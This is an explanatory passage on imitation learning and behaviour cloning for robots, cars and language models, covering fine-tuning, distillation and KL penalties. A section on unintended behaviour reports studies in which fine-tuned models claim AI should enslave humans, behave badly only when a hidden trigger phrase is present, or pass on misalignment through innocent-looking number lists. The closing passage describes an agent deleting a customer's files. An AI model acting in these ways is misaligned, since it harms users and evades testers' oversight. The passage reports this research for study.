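Developers can also create variety through domain randomisation, in which they train a policy in many simulated worlds with different colours, weights, friction or motor delays, so that the real world is likely to fall within the range. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that may end up outside that range and can stop mid-run.

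In this setting, the learner has complete demonstrations from the original environment, but its recordings of the same demonstrator in the new one show the situations but not the actions. A developer might have dashcam footage and steering commands from one city, and only footage from another. The dynamics of the two environments may differ in any way.

The method, SeqRejectron, considers every available policy that agrees with all the demonstrations. It picks one of these to act and a small group of others as validators. At each step, the agent continues only if every validator would take the same action, and otherwise it stops for good.

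For example, two policies may agree in the middle of the road but not on the verge, where the demonstrator never drove. When wind in the new environment pushes the car onto the verge, the car stops because the policies disagree.

The demonstrator's own policy is among those that fit, but the learner does not know which one it is. The danger is that this policy would disagree with the acting policy before any validator does. To see why a few validators can be enough, imagine that an opponent draws a policy at random and the learner draws K validators from the same distribution. On any given run, each of the K + 1 policies has the same chance of being the first to disagree on its own, so

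$$P(\text{the opponent's policy disagrees first}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K+1}$$

With 19 validators, this is at most 5%. Goel and colleagues then use a theorem from game theory to show that some way of drawing validators works about as well against every policy that fits the demonstrations. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the run or the number of policies.

For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is available to the learner, they prove two guarantees. The agent rarely stops in the original environment. In the new one, it incurs little more cost before stopping than the demonstrator would have incurred up to the same stopping rule. With n recordings of each kind and a set of policies Π, both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of the largest possible cost, shrink roughly in proportion to

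$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

The horizon has no separate effect, as in Foster and colleagues' result for cloning. With a simpler method that checks each step independently, the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the horizon.

This protection still requires a lot of data. Under Goel and colleagues' bounds, with a million possible policies, limiting both the stopping rate and the extra cost to 10% with 95% confidence takes about 110,000 complete demonstrations and 470,000 recordings without actions. Foster and colleagues' bound for an unchanged environment requires about 1,400 demonstrations. These are worst-case figures, and a particular problem may need far less data.

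The other drawback is that the agent may refuse to act. The guarantee does not limit how often the agent stops in the new environment, so an agent that stopped there immediately would satisfy it. Goel and colleagues can limit these stops only when the two environments are similar enough. If the new situations never appear in the demonstrations, the policies that fit the demonstrations may disagree about all of those situations.

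Stopping can be dangerous, for example on a motorway, so Goel and colleagues also analyse an agent that hands control to the demonstrator. They bound how badly the whole run can go, including any trouble the agent leaves for the demonstrator. In this version, when demonstrators sometimes act at random, the agent adds up the differences between the validators' action probabilities and its own, and hands over once the total passes a threshold. For such demonstrators, the number of complete demonstrations needed can grow at least as fast as 1/ε³ in the worst case, where ε is the permitted error. At that rate, halving the permitted error requires eight times as many demonstrations.

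The guarantee also weakens when the learner has no policy available that matches the demonstrator's. If the best available policy differs from the demonstrator's in 1% of runs, the bound gains a term equal to the square root of 0.01, or 10%, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Goel and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated lunar lander. The agent learned from 30 demonstrations in still air and then faced a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. With three validators and a suitable threshold, it rarely handed over control in still air but did so much more often in the wind. Raising the threshold reduced handovers but brought the total cost closer to that of ordinary cloning. To keep the computation manageable, they chose the validators with a simpler procedure than the one in their proofs, so the experiment illustrates the approach but does not test the guarantee.

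### Agents that ask and continue

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an agent that asks the demonstrator for a single action and then carries on. The agent acts in one endless run, with no separate training period and no resets, and the environment can change in any way.

The agent considers a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. At each step, it looks at the models that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to asking:

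$$P(a) = \min_{\nu}\,\nu(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1-\sum_a \min_{\nu}\,\nu(a)$$

Here ν ranges over the plausible models, and ν(a) is the probability that model ν gives to action a in the current situation. Suppose one model gives a 90% probability that the demonstrator turns left and 10% that they turn right, while another gives 60% and 40%. The agent turns left with probability 60%, turns right with probability 10%, and asks with the remaining 30%. If one model gave left a probability of 100% and the other gave right 100%, the agent would always ask.

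As long as the true model of the demonstrator remains plausible, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to derive a limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The limit applies to every such event, so a developer does not have to list the dangerous ones in advance.

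The drawback is that the agent has to query the demonstrator, mostly early on. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if we cube the probability of a query at each step and add up the results over unlimited time, the expected total is finite. If that expected total is at most B, the agent has a 10% or higher probability of querying on at most 1,000B steps on average. B grows if the developer sets a looser standard for plausibility, which keeps more models under consideration and makes the agent more cautious.

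The guarantee assumes that the true model is on the list and that the standard for plausibility is loose enough to keep it there. The demonstrator must also be available whenever the agent asks. Comparing so many models at every step is impractical for large systems, so a developer would probably use a handful of trained networks. Networks trained on the same recordings may all have learned to brake when the dashboard light is on. They would then all predict no braking when a pedestrian stepped out, so the agent would neither brake nor ask.

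## Language models trained on example answers

Developers use the behaviour cloning loss to train chatbots as well as robots. They first train a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but may not answer a question. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains that it may follow a question with more questions, because real texts sometimes do. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same training on prompts paired with good answers, which come from people or from another model.

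### Each token as an action

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, show that supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the example answer is the demonstration. If the question is "What is the color of the sky?" and the answer is "The color of the sky is blue", the training pairs include these:

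| Text so far | Recorded action |
|---|---|
| The question | The |
| The question, then "The" | color |
| The question, then "The color" | of |
| The question, then "The color of the sky is" | blue |

A final pair teaches the model to stop. Log loss fits the probability of whole runs, which here are whole answers. Sun and van der Schaar use this to show that fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,\pi) = E_{y\sim d}\left[\log\frac{d(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

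where x is the prompt, y is a whole answer, d gives the demonstrators' probabilities and π gives the model's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are the same. It grows very large if the model gives a tiny probability to an answer that demonstrators write, so the model learns to cover all their answers, including their mistakes.

Cloning is easier with text than with robots in some respects. Tokens come from a fixed list, so the horizon-free theorem for log loss applies more directly to text than to a robot arm's continuous movements. The environment only appends the chosen token, so the model can practise without a simulator and without breaking anything.

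But the model's output still becomes part of what it observes next, so once it has generated a false sentence, it has to continue text that contains that sentence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman named this in a talk as one source of hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

Tools make the environment complicated again. When a model can search the web or run programs, the text so far includes search results and error messages that the model did not generate and that may not resemble anything in the examples. Some actions also become hard to undo, since a model can correct a wrong sentence in the next one but may not be able to restore a deleted file.

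### Answers that need knowledge the model lacks

Suppose an example pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County". If the base model can already produce this fact, training teaches it to answer such questions from what it has learned. If it cannot, training still raises the probability of the answer. Goldberg, who builds on Schulman's talk, says the model may then either memorise this one fact, which is harmless but does not help with other questions, or learn to answer similar questions with a plausible county whether or not it has the fact.

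The problem resembles that of the imitator with the two boxes, which copied a demonstrator who knew where the prize was. The writer names Hubbard County because they know where Benedict is. The model receives only the question, so the examples can train it to answer questions about places confidently even when it has not learned the answer. Conversely, if the writer does not know a fact and answers "I don't know", the example trains the model to say the same even if it has learned the fact. Goldberg expects both errors when developers train one model on another's answers, because the two models have learned different facts.

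Reinforcement learning can reward a model for admitting ignorance. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. The cloning loss contains no such threshold. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model generates, so Goldberg suggests first using examples to teach the model to say "I don't know".

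One reader of Goldberg's post objected that the evidence pointed to the opposite conclusion. In OpenAI's own tests of InstructGPT, an early chatbot, the version trained only on example answers made up facts less often than either the base model or the version trained further by reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that it beat the reinforcement-trained version only at the largest model size.

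In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran a controlled test with Google's PaLM 2. To find out which facts the base model could recall, they asked it each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of examples that differed in how reliably the base model could recall the facts.

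The table gives the percentage of correct answers to new questions. "Early stop" means training ended when performance on separate development questions was highest, usually after five to ten passes through the examples. The last column covers only test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly.

| Facts in the training examples | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
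|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training on a mix of the two was stopped early, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. With longer training, accuracy fell steadily as the model learned more of them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a formula to the results in which accuracy drops by 0.83 percentage points for every tenth of the training set that consists of unknown facts the model has learned.

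This confirms that unknown facts can do harm, but it does not show that the model learned to bluff. A habit of bluffing should mainly affect questions the model cannot answer, yet after 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got 44% of the well-known questions wrong. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets the damage as forgetting, in which learning new facts disrupts old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged what the model had learned about earlier ones, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented the damage.

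Either explanation gives developers a reason to avoid example answers that go beyond the base model's knowledge. Repeated questioning gives a usable estimate of what a model knows, although Goldberg assumed that nobody could tell. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary instruction data. It classes each claim in an example answer as known or unknown to the base model, then changes the answer to match.

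### Copied style and copied ability

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned small public models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to reproduce its abilities cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged about 70% of the strongest imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models improved little except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which raters noticed more readily than errors. Using a larger base model helped more than adding examples.

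That result came from small early models and mostly short answers. More recent models can gain a lot from examples that contain the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a larger model solve about 20,000 maths problems, kept only solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned a base model with 14 billion weights on them. They trained other versions of the model on the same solutions without the reasoning, on worked reasoning from a simple arithmetic game called Countdown, or on lower-quality maths solutions. The table gives percentage scores on competition maths, coding, graduate-level science and instruction following.

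| Training examples | Maths | Coding | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Maths without reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown with reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Lower-quality maths | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

The Countdown examples contain no science or programming, yet the model improved at both. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned procedures such as checking a result and backtracking from a dead end. Weaker base models trained on the same reasoning examples improved little or got worse, and tended to produce longer answers. They seem to have copied the appearance of long reasoning, much as the earlier models had copied ChatGPT's style.

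The amount of training also matters. After one pass through the examples, the 14-billion-weight model was much better at maths, but its other scores had barely risen or had fallen. After eight passes, most of those other scores were above the base model's. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. A developer who stopped early could conclude that training on example answers does not generalise. Training for too long at a high learning rate eventually lowered the scores, including those for maths.

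### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that models learn less from example answers than from practice. In their card game, the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 during training. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes this rule. In a navigation task, the model learns to give directions such as "north" and then has to use directions such as "left".

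They trained one version of the model on correct answers and another by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

| Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
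| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, though only by a few points in the card game. It also depended on imitation, because Chu and colleagues started it from a fine-tuned model that already gave answers in the right format.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while some test prompts renamed them, for instance as letters or numbers. The fine-tuned model failed every puzzle with renamed moves. But when the test program accepted the original words despite the new instructions, a model that had failed with numbers solved 93% of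 the puzzles.

The model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. The names of the moves never changed during training, so the model could fit the examples without using that part of the prompt. Robot policies that ignore their instructions have the same fault. Lin and colleagues corrected the fault by giving the moves random names in each training example. They also added worked reasoning to some examples. The table shows the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that one of their two models solved.

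| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as letters | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Answers, varied names | 91 | 92 | 9 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 73 | 28 |
| Reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 10 |

Varied names solved the problem with instructions but did not help with harder puzzles, which also required worked reasoning. With varied names and worked reasoning, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning in every column. But the comparison has weaknesses: reinforcement learning worked badly on the other model, which solved only 43% of the original puzzles, and Lin and colleagues used the test scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.

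Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave fine-tuning too little data. Reinforcement learning typically generates several answers to each question, eight in their experiments, while fine-tuning often uses one. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on maths and tested it on 12 other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8, while fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did worse.

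They then matched the amount of data. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, nearly closed the gap, and adding some 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total closed it completely. This is surprising because cloning treats every example as correct, but Hou and colleagues suggest that answers with wrong endings still contain useful steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods, which the model used more often on the other tasks. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 10% of the examples came from a different, stronger model.

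Some of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. On one multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on the stronger model's answers scored 1.1%, far below random guessing. It had probably stopped giving answers in the format the test required.

Changing the examples removed most of the generalisation problem in these studies, so it is hard to blame the cloning loss for it. But Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model they had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and most of the examples in Hou and colleagues' best mixture also came from such a model. Someone therefore had to define a score, and a model had to find good answers by trial and error, before fine-tuning could copy them.

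### Learning from a teacher's scores

Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers trains the student model only on text that the teacher generated. On-policy distillation uses the student's own text instead, as DAgger uses the situations a clone reaches. Each round has four steps:

1. The student generates an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and calculates, at every position, how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
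3. The training program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's, token by token.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student then generates new answers.

A common version minimises

$$E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where π is the student, π_T is the teacher, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is the answer up to that point. Suppose the student writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", having given "Sydney" a probability of 60%, while the teacher gives it 2%. That token adds log 30, or about 3.4, to the total. A token to which both give the same probability adds nothing. A single score for the whole answer would show that it was wrong without showing where.

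This is also a KL divergence, but with the two distributions swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher writes. The swapped version penalises it for writing something the teacher would not, so the student can learn just one good way of answering.

On-policy distillation often works better than fine-tuning. Misspecification may explain this when a small student copies a large teacher, but developers also see an advantage when both models have the same design. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the teacher's mistakes explain the advantage in that case.

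They assume that at each step the teacher follows a good policy π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action at random from some noise distribution ν:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

The learner has to match the good policy rather than the noisy one. In the hardest cases, Sriraman and colleagues prove, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to

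$$\frac{1}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}$$

With a noise level of 5%, this factor is about 190 for answers of 100 tokens and 32,000 for answers of 200, because one early slip can spoil everything after it. Only about one recording in 170 has no slip in 100 tokens, and only one in 28,500 has none in 200. If a recording becomes useless after its first slip, the learner has very few good examples of how to finish, even if it knows how often the teacher slips and in what way.

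With on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, so the teacher's mistakes do not affect the text that follows. The teacher may be wrong at any one position, but its errors average out over many answers. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed in this setting grows at most with the square of the horizon. If the noise is unknown, their proof requires a deterministic good policy and limits on the noise.

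In one experiment, a small network had to add 31 numbers step by step and give the remainder after division by 7. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and every token after its first error was random. Ordinary fine-tuning learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million interactions. Standard on-policy distillation also failed. Only the version that Sriraman and colleagues derived from their theory succeeded, reaching perfect accuracy. In this version, the student generates practice answers by always choosing its most likely token instead of sampling at random. When the teacher made no errors, fine-tuning learned fastest.

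They also trained a student with 270 million weights on school maths problems, using a teacher with 1 billion weights that normally solved about 60% of them. To make the teacher noisy, they raised its temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, until it solved none. The student still learned something with one form of the new method, but scored 0% with fine-tuning and standard distillation. It could learn from the noisy teacher because a higher temperature brings the probabilities of tokens closer together without changing their order, so better tokens still had higher probabilities than worse ones. With the normal teacher, all the on-policy methods did better than fine-tuning.

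The theorem therefore gives a good reason to prefer a teacher's scores to its recordings, but the experiments do not show that standard distillation works well under noise. The experiments also used severe noise, and a teacher whose occasional errors left the rest of the answer intact would damage the recordings much less.

### Behaviour that the examples do not show

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on matters unrelated to the examples. When Ren and colleagues trained models on maths with worked reasoning, the models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their reasoning would include an excuse, such as that the answer was "for educational purposes". The effect was much weaker when the training examples left out the reasoning.

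Betley, Tan and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Because the researchers selected the eight questions, the 20% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

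In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class. The assistant's replies contained the same flawed code, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. The effect of training therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could miss the problem.

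The examples are consistent with a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well, and also with one that harms users whenever it can. The cloning loss does not distinguish between them, just as recordings of driving in the middle of the road do not show what to do on the verge. Pretraining then influences which of the two the model comes to resemble.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the training strengthened internal features associated with certain character types, including a toxic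 one. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour.

In those experiments, a person reading the training examples could see that something was wrong with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can also pass through examples that look meaningless. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and removed anything that was not a plain list. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these examples, using the same base model as the teacher but without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

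They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. About 10% of the student's answers to open questions were misaligned, while students trained on numbers from normal teachers almost never gave such answers.

The traits usually did not pass between models with different bases, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message that any reader could decode. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher's weights be the student's starting weights plus a small change Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to match them with squared error, its first small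 step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is never negative, so training on any prompts moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but it covers only one small step, so it does not predict how strongly a particular trait will pass on after full training.

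The effect can also be fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would choose differently. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed most of the effect, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But a developer who does not know which trait to look for cannot easily find those tokens. The risk is greatest when teacher and student share a base model, as they did for most of the examples in Hou and colleagues' best mixture.

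## Equalling and surpassing the demonstrator

An imitator that fits its demonstrator perfectly takes each action as often as the demonstrator does, so it performs exactly as well. Real imitators usually perform worse. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, for example, robots that learned a foraging task from a human operator scored clearly lower than the operator did.

Copying several demonstrators does not raise this ceiling by itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for k demonstrators who are equally likely to supply the action in every situation. With unlimited data, the model that minimises log loss gives each action the average of their probabilities:

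$$\hat f(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a\mid s)$$

A model that copies all the demonstrators has an expected score equal to the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best one's, provided each demonstrator is equally likely to act in every situation. But if people mostly answer questions about subjects they know well, the model might do better across subjects than any one of them.

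### When demonstrators make different mistakes

Suppose three chess players each understand a different third of all positions. In positions they understand, they always find the best move. Elsewhere they pick at random from ten moves, one of which is the best. Each player therefore finds the best move 40% of the time. In any position, one player gives the best move a probability of 1 and the other two give it 0.1, so a model that copies all three gives it

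$$\frac{1 + 0.1 + 0.1}{3} = 0.4$$

The model gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each of the other nine moves about 0.07. If it samples from these probabilities, it finds the best move 40% of the time, as often as each player it imitates, but if it always chooses the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

Lowering the temperature τ moves the model gradually from sampling to always choosing the most probable move. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares each probability before rescaling. If the best move has a probability of 40% and the squares of the other moves' probabilities add up to 0.04, the best move's probability becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%.

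This works like a majority vote, so it fails when most of the players make the same mistake. If the two players who don't understand a position both choose the same bad move, the model gives that move a probability of two thirds. Lowering the temperature then makes the model choose it more often.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from the website Lichess. They trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without giving them the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another from those up to 1,300, and the third from those up to 1,500. They then rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

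At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Stockfish estimated that lowering the temperature from 1 raised the 1,000 network's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The chance changed little in most positions but rose by more than five percentage points in some, as one would expect if voting removes occasional blunders.

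Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in this way. They found that the moves in the data became less varied as the rating limit rose, but they could measure this only in common positions, which exclude most of the middle of the game. The explanation therefore remains a hypothesis.

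*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this effect skill denoising and says it works only when the demonstrators' errors are uncorrelated, they have all faced the same range of situations, and the test stays within that range. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Adding an objective to imitation

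Developers usually add a stated objective to go beyond what cloning alone achieves. The cloning loss does not reflect how much harm a departure from the demonstrator would do. A car that passes parked vehicles slightly too closely can match a human driver almost perfectly and still clip one of them.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), of the self-driving car company Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for cloning to handle complex driving. They altered the recorded drives to create collisions and departures from the road, then added penalties for such events and an incentive to make progress.

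In later work at Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined cloning with reinforcement learning. They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco and trained the policy to maximise

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first part is the expected total reward, in which γ gives later steps less weight. The second is the cloning objective, weighted by λ. The reward R is negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and zero otherwise. A car parked safely in an empty street therefore gets the highest possible reward, and only the cloning part favours driving.

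The table compares policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. The first two columns of results give the percentage of ten-second simulated scenes in which the car hit something or left the road. The last gives the distance the car covered as a percentage of the human driver's.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8 | 3.6 | 98 |
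| Adversarial imitation | 4.2 | 2.5 | 97 |
| Reward only | 4.3 | 5.6 | 71 |
| Cloning and reward | 2.6 | 2.8 | 88 |

The combined policy was safest in the hardest scenes, where demonstrations are scarce. Across all scenes, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often and covered more distance. The combined policy was slower because its reward penalised danger but gave no credit for progress. Adding a small reward for progress largely corrected this without much loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

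Other failures also reflected what the reward left out. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the adversarial one. Seven of the combined policy's failures involved moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, compared with none of the adversarial policy's. In another 15, a simulated vehicle ran into the car. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not react when the car drove differently from the original driver, so some of these collisions might not happen on a real road.

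Cloning is still the dominant way to train driving policies, according to *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025). The survey sorts the newer methods by three choices. Developers can either disturb recorded drives or let the policy drive. They can get the consequences from real roads, a simulator or a model that generates video, and they can train the policy by imitation, reward or both. Many current systems go directly from camera images to actions, so practice in a simulator takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to produce realistic images at every step.

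### A robot that improves through practice

In robotics, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe how Physical Intelligence improved a successor to π0.5 through the robot's own experience. Their method, RECAP, starts with a policy trained on demonstrations and then repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
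2. A second network, called a value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The training program labels each recorded action "positive" or "negative", depending on how much better or worse things went afterwards than the value function had predicted. It always labels human corrections positive.
4. The policy trains by imitation on all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. When the robot acts, that input is set to "positive".

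Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The robot is now 20 steps ahead of the original prediction, so the action that began this stretch would probably receive a positive label. The policy still learns by copying actions, but the actions it should prefer are now determined by a stated objective, which subtracts 1 for every step and a large amount for a failed attempt.

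In making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On a simpler task with T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 practice attempts without human corrections raised the robot's output by 50%.

A stricter test required the robot to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It learned this because people had decided that a downward collar counted as failure.

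These are strong results for difficult physical tasks, although they come from the developer's own tests. The tests compared the robot with earlier versions of itself, so they don't show that it outperformed the people who had operated it. People also still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

Starting from imitation probably greatly reduced the amount of practice Amin and colleagues' model needed. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that QT-Opt, an early robot system based on reinforcement learning, trained on more than 580,000 real grasps. But the two systems did different tasks, and Amin and colleagues' model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

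### Penalising departures from the imitation policy

A policy that practises against a flawed objective may learn to exploit the flaw. Developers can limit this by penalising the policy for moving away from the imitation policy π₀. A common version maximises

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right] - \beta\,E_\pi\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and β sets the strength of the penalty. As in on-policy distillation, the KL divergence penalises the new policy for doing what the imitation policy would rarely do. For a single decision, the best policy is

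$$\pi(a\mid o) \propto \pi_0(a\mid o)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(o,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where A is how much better the action scores than the imitation policy's average.

Suppose the imitation policy chooses one action 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rarer action scores one point more. With β = 1, the new policy chooses the rarer action about 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.6% of the time. If the imitation policy gave an action a probability of zero, the new policy would never choose it, however high its score.

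But an imitator trained on limited data can rarely rule an action out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can therefore fail in novel situations. For example, even if the demonstrator would never delete a customer's files, the imitator might give deletion a probability of 1% in a situation unlike any in the recordings. An agent that also deletes the files 1% of the time incurs no penalty, and one that always deletes them incurs a penalty of only log 100, or about 4.6. Both agents' divergence from the demonstrator would be infinite.

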